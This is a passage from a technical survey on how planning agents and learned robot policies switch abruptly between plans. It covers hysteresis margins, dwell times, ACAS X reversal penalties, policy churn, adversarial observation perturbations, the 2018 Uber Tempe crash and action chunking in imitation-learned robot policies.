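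The guarantee holds for any step length. Errors of up to 0.8 require a band width of 1.6, so the guarantee does not quite cover the run of zeros at a width of 1.5.

They warn that too large a margin can make a system "obstinate rather than decisive". The right value also depends on the cost function. A $\mu$ of 4.48 suits this vehicle because its costs grow exponentially with height. If the two-route robot used the same value to compare route lengths, it would stay on its side of the block until that route was more than 45 metres long, even if the other was only 10 metres.

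### Hysteresis in global obstacle avoidance

In control theory, *hybrid feedback* combines continuous motion with a remembered mode that changes in jumps. Researchers use it to bring a robot to its target from every starting point in a space with obstacles. A continuous rule without memory can't do this, for a topological reason related to Farber's theorem. For instance, if the target attracts the robot and a pillar repels it, the two effects cancel at a point behind the pillar, and the robot stops there. Very few starting points lead to such a point, but suitably chosen noise, however small, can hold a robot there.

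Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, use three modes to solve the problem for one round obstacle. In the first, the robot heads straight for the target. In the other two, it moves around the obstacle at a constant distance, towards a guide point on one side or the other.

The robot changes modes at the edges of two nested regions that the paper calls helmets. They cover the part of the obstacle's surface where heading straight for the target would bring the robot closer to the obstacle. The robot starts to go round when it enters the inner helmet and heads for the target again only when it leaves the outer one. Suppose the obstacle is a pillar with a radius of one metre, centred four metres from the target. The inner helmet could reach 1.2 metres from the pillar's centre and the outer one 1.5 metres.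 A robot that has just entered at 1.2 metres would have to appear 30 centimetres further out before its distance from the pillar could make it change back.

*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) extends the method to any number of ellipsoidal obstacles. The gap between the helmets keeps the robot from switching endlessly at one spot. The robot remains safe as long as the obstacles don't touch, but the proof that it arrives also requires them to be far enough apart. Going round a long, flat obstacle can take the robot far from its target and into the path of another obstacle, and in some layouts these detours repeat and it never arrives. Hysteresis stops rapid switching at a boundary, but it can't prevent these repeated detours.

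*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (Wang and Tayebi, 2024) uses a fixed margin, $\delta$. The controller switches when the current value exceeds the lowest available value by at least $\delta$. The value never rises between switches, and each switch lowers it by at least $\delta$. If it starts at 10 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the robot can switch at most 20 times.

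Their proof also puts an upper limit on the margin $\delta$, because at every point where the robot could get stuck, some alternative must be better by more than $\delta$. If the robot is behind the pillar and its best alternative is better by only 0.4, a margin of 0.5 will keep it there permanently.

Hysteresis does not necessarily make the path longer. The controller in *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation* (Cheniouni, Berkane and Tayebi, 2024) takes the shortest path around a single spherical obstacle if it starts in the right mode. All these guarantees assume a simplified robot, a point that can immediately move in any direction. A car with a limited turning circle would need a different controller.

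### Dwell times

A *dwell time* is the minimum time the agent must keep a plan after adopting it. It limits how often the agent can switch, however large the errors are. A dwell time of two seconds, for example, allows at most 30 switches a minute.

A dwell time works best when following a plan strengthens the reasons for keeping it. Suppose the two-route robot goes right and doesn't reconsider for one second. By then it has driven a metre, and the right-hand route looks at least 7 centimetres shorter than the left, even if the camera's estimate of the block's position has since shifted two centimetres in the left route's favour. With camera errors of ten centimetres, one second isn't quite enough, because the left route can still look 0.2 centimetres shorter. After two seconds, the right-hand route looks 12 centimetres shorter, so the robot keeps to it.

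If progress on a plan doesn't strengthen the case for keeping it, the dwell time only slows the thrashing. An agent choosing between two equally good suppliers might switch every two seconds instead of ten times a second. A dwell time also delays the response to a real change, unless the designer adds exceptions.

### Priced reversals in aircraft collision avoidance

A planner can also penalize switching in its objective. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X does this for the advisories that tell pilots to climb or descend. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how its developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. They assign a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an advisory, and further penalties to reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. A computer works out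 the best action for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table, which the aircraft consults once a second.

For a single decision, a fixed switching cost has the same effect as a margin of that size. If ACAS X assigned a cost of 1,000 to a collision and 1 to a reversal, it would reverse an advisory if this lowered the probability of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points, other things being equal. ACAS X also considers future switches, so it can delay an advisory that it would probably have to reverse. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that the system handles uncertainty about the present situation separately, when it looks up the action.

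*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) explains that ACAS X penalizes reversals because pilots find them surprising and possibly confusing. The developers adjusted the penalties over nine rounds of simulation. The resulting system issued fewer than half as many reversals and altitude-crossing advisories as TCAS, the older rule-based system, and its collision risk was 59% lower. ACAS X differs from TCAS in many other ways, so the penalty on reversals can't explain all of the improvement. But the results show that a system can change its advice less often without becoming less safe.

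Forbidding reversals can be fatal. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had issued instructions for one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the first pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by switching the second pilot's instruction to a climb, but its logic did not allow this reversal. If reversals carry a finite penalty instead, the system can still reverse when the danger is great enough.

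### Fixed tie-breaks

The simplest rule applies only when two options have exactly the same cost, and it always picks the same one. In an example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the computer always chooses to descend when climbing and descending tie. Without such a rule, a planner may choose differently each time for reasons unrelated to the world, such as the order in which its search stored two routes.

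Exact ties are common on grid maps, where two routes can both be twelve squares long. A fixed rule such as "prefer the right" breaks these ties the same way every time. But if sensor noise changes the cost of one square by 0.01, the routes no longer tie and the rule doesn't apply.

| Method | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Switching margin | Switches for gains smaller than the margin | Errors are larger than the margin |
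| Dwell time | Switches in quick succession | The options still look equal when the time is up |
| Switching cost in the objective | Switches that aren't worth their cost, now or later | The model of future events is wrong |
| Fixed tie-break | Random choices between exactly equal plans | Any noise in the costs |

### Detecting flips during execution

A designer who doesn't know the size of the errors can let the agent watch for thrashing and respond when it occurs. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes detectors for this and other faults, which he calls neuroses. His detector for "action flip-flop" looks at a recent window of planning cycles and fires if at least two of these conditions hold:

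- The first step of the plan often changes, although the two best plans differ in cost by no more than 1% to 3%.
- The first steps alternate, as in right, left, right, left.
- The early part of the plan changes a lot, but the cost hardly improves.
- The agent replans often but gets closer to its goal only slowly.

The two-route robot with the alternating camera error would meet the first two conditions within a second, since its routes differ by less than 0.2%. Howard's response combines several of the methods above. The agent commits to the first few steps of its previous plan, accepts a new plan only if it is better by a set margin, and breaks exact ties by a fixed rule. It can also average fluctuating costs over time, or replan less often while no new observations arrive.

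A related fault occurs when the agent's priorities fluctuate. Suppose a robot chooses between a short, risky route and a long, safe one, and gives risk more weight after a near miss. If that weight rises and falls around a critical value, the robot keeps switching routes even though the map hasn't changed. Howard suggests smoothing the weight and using two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The robot might choose the safe route when the weight rises above 0.6 and return to the risky one only when it falls below 0.4.

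These detectors and responses are proposals. Howard's only simulation concerns a different fault, in which an agent avoids places where it once found bad food. In one case, the agent took twelve moves when ten would have been enough. It did not flip between plans, so the simulation doesn't test the flip detectors. More commitment would not have solved the problem, because the agent was already sticking to a poor route.

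### When to override the commitment

Howard lets three conditions end a commitment early:

1. **Safety.** The predicted risk of the current plan rises above a limit.
2. **A large gain.** A new plan is better by several times the usual margin.
3. **New information.** The agent observes something that invalidates the earlier comparison, such as a blocked corridor.

The second condition matters only during a dwell time, because at other times the ordinary margin already lets the agent switch. The third can also correct a false alarm from the flip detector. If people really do block two gaps in turn, the robot's plans alternate and it makes little progress, which sets off the detector. But each blockage is new information, so the robot may still change its route.

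A safety override should take effect at once, whatever the margin or dwell time. But it can cause thrashing if the estimated risk hovers around the limit. Suppose the right-hand route is 30 centimetres shorter than the left, the switching margin is 5 centimetres and the limit on collision risk is 1%. When the estimated risk on the right rises to 1.1%, the robot moves to the left. When the estimate falls to 0.9%, the right is permitted again, and the robot moves back because the saving in distance exceeds the margin.

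A larger switching margin would stop this, but it would also make the robot ignore real improvements of up to 30 centimetres. It is better to give the risk two thresholds as well. The robot leaves the right-hand route as soon as the risk exceeds 1%, and considers it again only when the risk falls below 0.5%. If both routes exceed the limit, the robot should brake.

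## Evidence that learned policies change abruptly

A learned policy, such as a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, usually has no list of routes to inspect, so researchers have to find its abrupt changes by measurement. They have looked for jumps between nearby observations, between successive training updates, and between slightly different tasks or environments.

A jump in action need not cause a jump in outcome, and the outcome can also jump while the action stays the same:

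| What happens to the two-route robot | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The camera shifts the block by four centimetres | Jumps to the other side | Almost the same |
| The block sticks out one centimetre further than the camera shows | Unchanged | The robot hits the corner |
| A camera fault hides the block | Jumps to straight ahead | The robot hits the block |

Researchers therefore need to count changed actions to see how many decisions flipped, and measure the *return*, the total reward an agent collects, to see whether the changes did any harm.

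### Small changes to the observation

*RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, credits Huang and colleagues with first showing systematically that small changes to the input can make learned policies fail. In 2017, they took agents that had learned to play Atari games from the screen and changed each pixel slightly to make the agent's preferred action less likely. A change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), often cut the score by half or more.

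Such a tiny change works because its effects add up across thousands of pixels. Suppose the screen has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and each affects the lead of one action over another with a weight of 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.001 in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls by 0.071. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically moves by only 0.0008, which is 84 times less.

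In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem in a model that the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. In this model, an attacker can replace each observation with a nearby one, but the true state stays the same. When they tested agents on the game Pong, they allowed changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A standard agent that had won 21–0 lost 0–21, but an agent they had trained to resist such changes still won.

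That resistance may not extend to other perturbations. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites Korkmaz's 2023 finding that even the most robust agents of the time remained vulnerable to changes in certain directions that did not depend on the policy.

These experiments measure outcomes, and a large drop in return can come from one or a few flipped actions or from many small deviations. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan with world models, notes that attacking only selected frames can spoil behaviour over a long period. In Pong, a wrong move matters most when the ball is about to arrive. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors also build up, because each wrong action changes the situations that follow.

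Developers often respond by training agents on attacked observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a method that regularly adds altered states to the agent's memory of past experience, chosen to make its value estimates as wrong as possible. The attacks must be strong enough for the agent to learn much from them, but not so strong that the task becomes unsolvable.

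*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) trains an agent that chooses its actions from the attacked observation, while the algorithm computes the learning target from the true state. After training, the agent sees only the observation. The experiments measure return with and without an attacker, which matters because a defence may lower performance when there is no attack.

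Attack experiments show that policies can fail on observations very close to ones they handle well. They don't show how often ordinary camera noise would cause such a failure, since random errors rarely combine to push a policy toward failure the way an attacker's chosen errors do.

### Policy churn during training

Training changes a policy in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared an agent's network before and after a single update, using states from the agent's recent experience. *Policy churn* is the share of these states in which the network's preferred action changed.

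In DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. In a second, quite different agent, the average was about 6%. Over the ten million updates of a typical DQN run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

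Most of these flips seem to have little effect on the outcome. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, the chosen action still flipped in about 5% of states at every update. Schaul and colleagues point out that many different policies can be equally good. For example, the controls may have no effect on a character that is already falling, and going up and then left can lead to the same place as going left and then up.

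They tested several explanations:

- **Interchangeable actions.** Most flips were not between actions that do the same thing.
- **Changing data.** Churn stayed high when the agent trained on data from a fixed policy.
- **Changing targets.** Churn also stayed high when the network learned from observed returns and not from its own estimates.
- **Small action gaps.** An algorithm that widens these gaps reduced churn substantially.
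- **Deep networks.** Churn fell dramatically when only a linear layer continued to learn.

Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably needs both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update affects every state. Small action gaps then make flips more likely.

Churn can be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. Agents usually explore by occasionally acting at random, but in many games they learned just as well without this. When the researchers removed the random actions and also made the agent act with a rarely updated copy of its network, learning often collapsed. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit. At one update per 16 frames and 60 frames a second, the agent gets a new policy about every four and a half minutes, so it can explore without its policy changing several times a second.

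Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in three other common algorithms, PPO, TD3 and SAC. They describe a cycle in which changes in the value estimates alter the policy, and the policy changes then distort the next value estimates.

PPO limits policy changes only in the states in the current batch. Suppose the limit allows the probability of an action to rise by 20%. If earlier updates have raised it by 15% in some state, and an update on other states raises it by another 10%, the probability is now $1.15 \times 1.10 = 1.265$ times its original value. This exceeds the limit, but PPO does not detect it because that state is not in the current batch.

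Their remedy, called CHAIN, adds a penalty for changes in states outside the batch:

$$\text{usual loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} d\big(\pi_t(s),\, \pi_{t-1}(s)\big).$$

Here $B$ is a separate batch of states, $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t-1}$ are the current and previous policies, $d$ is the distance between their outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When PPO trained a simulated humanoid with a network four times wider than usual, the penalty raised the average return from 2,998 to 4,831. The penalty also raised the score in five of six maze tasks in which the agent learned from fixed data, and lowered it in the sixth.

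Tang and Berseth measure both actions and outcomes, so their results suggest that reducing churn can improve learning. This is compatible with churn also helping exploration, because agents need much less churn than DQN produces, and CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it.

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that when agents learn a series of tasks, churn gets worse as they lose the ability to learn, and that reducing churn helps them keep it. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes a change to the network's layers for the same purpose. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses a related measure of the difference between successive policies to estimate how unstable training still is.

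Churn stops when training stops, so it matters during operation only if the agent keeps learning or receives an updated network. An updated network may make different choices from the old one even if its average score is the same.

### Small changes to the environment

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a tiny change in how the world responds can greatly change what an agent learns. It studies methods that treat reinforcement learning as prediction. The agent tries actions, records the results, and learns to predict which action it took, given the starting state, the result and the number of steps. It then repeats this cycle with its new policy. To use the policy, someone gives it a desired result and a number of steps as a command. Upside-down and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning both work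 roughly this way.

A simplified case shows how such a policy can jump. Suppose an agent can reach a goal only by a rare accident, with probability $\alpha$ after action A and $2\alpha$ after action B. If it tries both equally often, B accounts for two thirds of its successes, so it learns to choose B two thirds of the time. In another environment, with the two probabilities swapped, it learns to choose B one third of the time. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the environments become identical because the goal becomes unreachable in both, but the agent still chooses B two thirds of the time in one and one third in the other. The chance of success doesn't jump, because it falls to zero under both policies.

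Štrupl and colleagues prove that, after any finite number of learning cycles, the chance of reaching the goal varies continuously near any deterministic environment, one in which each action always has the same result. The policies themselves can be discontinuous there. In the authors' calculations, the chance of success also appears to jump near one non-deterministic environment. They gradually changed the environment toward this one in two different ways, and the chance of success did not approach its value there.

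The proofs of continuity for unlimited training need extra conditions, such as there being only one best policy. These conditions are unnecessary if the agent mixes some randomness into its policy after every cycle. This has a similar effect to entropy regularisation in Xu's analysis.

This work varies how the environment responds to actions but keeps the reward fixed, so it doesn't test Xu's Policy Cliff argument about small changes in reward. It also assumes a finite number of states and unlimited data, and a neural network trained on limited data could behave differently.

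### Responding to real changes and ignoring disturbances

A policy that always produced the same movement would never flip, but it would be useless. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) therefore measured two properties of robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations.

To calculate *state responsiveness*, the researchers took two moments a few steps apart in the same demonstration and measured how much the policy's planned movements changed between them. They divided the typical change by the change in the demonstrated movements. A score of 1 means that the planned movements changed as much as the demonstrated ones.

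*Disturbance stability* measures how little the policy reacts to a small bump:

1. Restore a saved moment in a simulated kitchen task.
2. Carry out the intended action for one step and record the new observation.
3. Restore the same moment, carry out a slightly altered action, and record that observation too.
4. Sample 32 action chunks from the policy for each observation and measure the distance between the two sets.
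5. Subtract the distance between two sets sampled from the undisturbed observation, because many policies vary at random anyway.

Dividing the result by this random variation gives the relative effect of the disturbance, so a lower number means higher stability.

They compared four ways of producing an action chunk. A *continuous* policy outputs exact numbers, while a *discrete* one chooses each number from 512 bins. Either can produce the chunk in one pass or refine it over several steps. The table gives responsiveness for moments four steps apart and stability for the smallest disturbance:

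| Type of policy | Responsiveness | Random variation | Extra change after disturbance | Relative effect | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, one pass | 0.58 | 0 | 0.15 | Undefined | 38.8% |
| Continuous, refined | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.06 | About 51% |
| Discrete, one pass | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 2.13 | 27.1% |
| Discrete, refined | 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 52.3% |

The discrete one-pass policy followed real changes most closely but had the lowest success rate. It chooses every number in the chunk separately, so it can combine parts of two incompatible movements, such as pushing a door and holding still. A sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the observation raised its success rate to 49.2%. Without this technique, the refined policies succeeded more often than the others, although they changed less than the demonstrator did.

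The relative effect can make a policy look steadier than it is. After a disturbance, the discrete refined policy changed almost as much as the discrete one-pass policy (0.23 compared with 0.30). It scores far better on relative effect mainly because its random variation is about nine times as large. Two of its samples from the same observation differ by more than five times the effect of the disturbance. A robot that draws a new sample may therefore change course even if nothing has disturbed it. The same problem arises when a robot switches between action chunks.

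Both measures concern actions, and Yi and colleagues measured task success separately. The comparison covers only four types of policy, so it can't establish that either property causes success. The responsiveness scores also include random variation, and some change between chunks is inevitable because the later chunk covers a later part of the movement.

Even so, a policy should not simply ignore small changes, because it can't judge from the size of a change whether to respond. The disturbances moved the robot's measured position by about 0.003 to 0.021 in normalised units. One step of a demonstration typically moved the state by 0.018, which is within that range, and the demonstrator's next movements changed considerably.

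### Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits

A *smoothness penalty* makes a policy less sensitive by penalizing it during training when nearby observations lead to different actions. Zhang and colleagues used one to protect their Pong agent. The policy can still change abruptly where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. CHAIN instead compares two versions of the policy on the same observation.

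A *Lipschitz limit* is a hard bound. If the limit is $L$, then for any two observations $x$ and $y$,

$$|\pi(x) - \pi(y)| \le L\,|x - y|.$$

One way to limit how much a network's output can change relative to its input is to restrict every layer. If each of three layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the output can change by at most $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ times as much as the input.

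A Lipschitz limit causes errors where the correct action jumps. The two-route robot should turn 11 degrees right or 11 degrees left, depending on where the block is. If the limit lets its heading change by at most 2 degrees for each centimetre the block moves, the 22-degree switch is spread over at least 11 centimetres of block positions. Within that band, the robot turns too little for either route, and in the middle it drives straight at the block. In general, if two correct actions are $D$ apart and the Lipschitz limit is $L$, the band of wrong actions is at least $D/L$ wide. Lowering $L$ makes the robot less sensitive to camera noise but widens the band.

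Networks can round off a jump even without a smoothness penalty. Yi and colleagues trained their four types of policy network on simple curves with fine detail. When the detail was a smooth wave, the discrete one-pass network had about 250 times the error of the continuous one. When the detail was a square wave, which jumps between two levels and so has no finite Lipschitz limit, the continuous networks rounded off the corners, and the continuous one-pass network had 3.2 times the error of the discrete one.

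Yi and colleagues also trained a continuous network on values rounded to the centres of the bins. It behaved like the ordinary continuous network, so rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. The discrete network probably differs because it scores every bin and picks the highest, so its choice can jump even when the scores vary smoothly.

A designer can use the same separation by limiting how fast the action values change with the observation, while leaving the choice between actions discrete. If each value changes by at most $L$ times the change in the observation, Pokou's bound implies that no change smaller than $g/(2L)$ can flip a decision with an action gap of $g$. With $g = 0.5$ and $L = 10$, this threshold is 0.025. The threshold shrinks toward zero near a tie, so the agent still needs a switching margin. For the two-route robot, it makes sense to smooth the steering along each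 route and let the choice of route change abruptly.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation shows how abrupt changes inside a system can leave its plan unchanged for too long.

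The system classified every object it detected and used the object's class and earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It treated an object newly classified as unknown as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
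| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the pedestrian until the crash, but the system never predicted that she would continue across the road. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction placed her outside the car's path, so the system did not plan to avoid her. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

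By then the system treated the situation as an emergency, and it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. After the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

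An earlier response could have made a large difference. The car was about 50 metres from the collision point 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

Other failures contributed to the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to put only one operator in the car.

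Keeping the first classification would not have solved the problem, since the system first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. Her position and movement were useful however the system classified her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when it can't avoid a collision.

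## How long learned robot and driving policies should follow one plan

Many robot policies draw their movements at random from a learned distribution, so they can produce different plans from the same camera image. A robot that replans less often has fewer chances to switch to a different plan, but it reacts later when something moves.

### Action chunks and their two horizons

Policies that learn from human demonstrations often predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, from the latest observation. The *prediction horizon* $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk, and the *execution horizon* $s$ is the number the robot carries out before it switches to a new chunk. If the two-route robot predicts 20 actions at ten per second and carries out ten, it looks two seconds ahead, replans every second and discards the other ten actions, much as MPC does.

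*Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in choosing $s$. The first action in a chunk is based on the most recent observation, so it responds best to unexpected changes. Later actions are based on older observations, but they continue a movement that the policy planned as a whole.

### Right in one chunk and left in the next

Suppose 100 people have steered the two-route robot past the block, half on each side. A policy that imitates them well will choose each side about half the time when the robot is on the centre line. Every demonstrator stuck to one side, but a policy that receives only the current image has no record of the side it chose a second ago.

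Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLA*, give the probability that two successive chunks follow different routes:

$$P_{\text{switch}} = 1 - \sum_z p_t(z)\,p_{t+s}(z),$$

where $p_t(z)$ is the probability of choosing route $z$ at time $t$. With even odds, the probability is 1/2. If both chunks favour the right with probability 0.9, it is $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. A robot that draws five chunks at even odds on its way to the block keeps to one side only one time in sixteen.

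In practice, once the robot is clearly on one side, the odds shift toward staying there, because nearly all demonstrations from that point continue on the same side. A robot with a long execution horizon gets that far on its first chunk, while one with a short horizon may sample many chunks when the odds are still close to even.

Averaging two contradictory chunks is worse than following either. One steers 11 degrees right and the other 11 degrees left, so their average steers the robot straight into the block. Two chunks to the right and one to the left average 3.7 degrees right, which moves the robot only 32 centimetres off the centre line by the time it reaches the block, when it needs about a metre. A policy that minimises squared error on these demonstrations also averages the two directions, but within a single prediction, which is one reason developers use policies that draw samples.

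### Joining a new chunk to the old one

*Temporal ensembling*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages anyway:

1. Compute a new chunk at every step and keep the earlier ones.
2. Collect every chunk's prediction for the present moment.
3. Carry out their weighted average.

This method removes jitter when the chunks agree on the route. Weng and colleagues compared it with carrying out eight actions per chunk. In a simulated task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the change in success rate ranged from −3.4 to +4.3 percentage points, depending on the type of policy. When the robot had to attach a leg to a table, success fell from 50.2% to 43.6% with one policy and from 63.8% to 53.0% with another.

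*Bidirectional decoding*, from Liu and colleagues, draws many chunks from the same observation and picks one. It favours chunks that agree with the previous chunk where the two overlap, and chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained policy more than that of a weaker one. If the two-route robot is going right and draws 20 chunks, each equally likely to go left or right, at least one will almost certainly go right, so the robot can stay on its side without averaging. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the method gained at most five points over ordinary chunking, and it has to draw 20 chunks for every decision.

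Neither method allows for the time it takes to compute a chunk. *Real-time chunking*, which Black, Galliker and Levine presented in 2025, does. Suppose that the two-route robot starts a computation after the tenth action of its 20-action chunk, and the computation takes as long as three actions:

1. The robot keeps following the old chunk. It will have carried out actions 11 to 13 before the new chunk is ready, so the algorithm fixes these as the new chunk's first three actions.
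2. For actions 14 to 20, the algorithm pulls the new chunk towards the old one, and the pull weakens for later actions.
3. The policy fills in actions 21 to 30 freely.
4. The robot switches chunks at action 14, where the two join.

The technique fills in the rest of a chunk after its fixed actions, much as photo software fills in the missing part of an image. It needs no retraining, and it works with policies that build a chunk by gradually removing noise, because the algorithm can correct the chunk at each stage. If the three fixed actions steer right, the rest of the chunk will probably continue right, since few demonstrators swerved from one side to the other.

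Weng and colleagues use a small network to choose, at each step, among the actions that the robot's last eight chunks predicted for that step. They train this selector in simulation by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task, and leave the original policy fixed. On the pushing task, success rates rose from 33.0–72.6% to 78.1–96.0%. The selector tended to choose newer predictions while the robot was gripping or inserting a part, and more often stayed with the same chunk while the robot was carrying one.

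The selector had extra training that the averaging and sampling methods didn't, so the comparison favours it. Direct fine-tuning with reinforcement learning did even better than the selector on the table leg task, at 83.7% compared with 74.4%, but it failed on several other tasks.

The same experiments show that too much consistency can lower the success rate. Weng and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the next action in the current chunk. On the table leg, the success rate was 68.1% without the penalty, 74.4% with a small one and 67.5% with one five times as large. The movements became smoother with each increase in the penalty.

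### Recent images as a memory of the choice

A robot may also need information about what it has just done. Suppose it has to move a slice of bread from a plate to a skillet and later back to the plate. While it holds the bread in mid-air, a single image doesn't show which way the bread should go.

Lian and colleagues built a benchmark of 12 simulated tasks with this kind of ambiguity. For a typical ambiguous image, about half of the most similar images came from situations that required a different next move. The IntentVLA policy therefore also receives the previous 16 images from the robot's head camera, about half a second of video. A separate network compresses them first.

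To measure whether successive chunks agree, Lian and colleagues use the *inter-chunk consistency error*:

$$\text{ICC}_t = \frac{1}{H-s}\sum_{j=s}^{H-1}\left\|\hat a^{(t)}_{t+j} - \hat a^{(t+s)}_{t+j}\right\|^2.$$

Here $\hat a^{(t)}_{t+j}$ is the action for time $t+j$ in the chunk computed at time $t$. The formula averages the squared difference between the old and new chunks' predictions over the steps they share. If the two-route robot's old chunk steers 11 degrees right and the new one steers 10 degrees right, the error is 1. If the new one steers 11 degrees left, the error is $22^2 = 484$.

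| Policy | Average success on the 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 9.0% |
| Also given four images spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA | 45.8% |

IntentVLA had a lower consistency error than the policy with four extra images on every task, averaging 0.181 compared with 0.219. The drop in error was modest and the gain in success was much larger, so the history may have benefits besides closer agreement between chunks.

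IntentVLA was tested on a real two-armed robot that had to put four snacks in a bag. Over 50 trials, it bagged an average of 1.86 snacks, compared with 1.20 for the policy that used only the current image. That policy could start towards one snack and turn to another after replanning.

The extra images cut the number of chunks the computer could produce from 11.8 to 7.5 per second. In a separate simulated test, success at putting a spoon on a towel fell from 83.0% to 70.8% with the extra images. Lian and colleagues suggest that the current image already contains what the robot needs for that task, and that the history may distract the policy from the thin spoon. A short history also can't help if the deciding event happened before it began.

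### How many actions to carry out

A robot that carries out only one action per chunk always acts on fresh information, but its success rate can drop sharply. When Weng and colleagues reduced the execution horizon from eight actions to one, success on the pushing task fell from 72.6% to 64.9% with the best policy and from 33.0% to 0.2% with the weakest. Success fell to zero on every furniture task.

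The effect of choosing several actions at a time depends on how the agent learned. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach goals in simulation, either *online*, where the agent gathers its own experience, or *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings. Agents that chose three actions at a time succeeded more often than agents that chose one, with a relative gain of 93% over 11 online tasks and 32% over 18 offline manipulation tasks.

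Korniak and colleagues then made the three-action agents replan after every action. This did not significantly change average success across 21 offline tasks. Online, the agents' success fell well below that of agents trained to choose single actions.

The researchers don't know why the results differ, and the online and offline settings used different tasks and training procedures. One possible reason is that the online agents always carried out whole chunks while gathering experience, so they had never practised replanning after each action. The offline result shows that chunks can improve learning even if the agent later carries out only the first action of each chunk.

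Replanning should matter most when objects move. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* with $\pi_{0.5}$, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used two simulated benchmarks and three tasks on a real robot arm, including picking a red cube from a conveyor belt.

The best prediction horizon was one second in both simulations. The best execution horizon on the conveyor differed even between two versions of the same policy. The version with less training did best when it executed 5 actions per chunk, at 71.1%, and the version with more training did best with 15, at 66.7%. The version with more training hardly moved during the first few actions of each chunk. When it replanned early, the scene had barely changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and never got past it.

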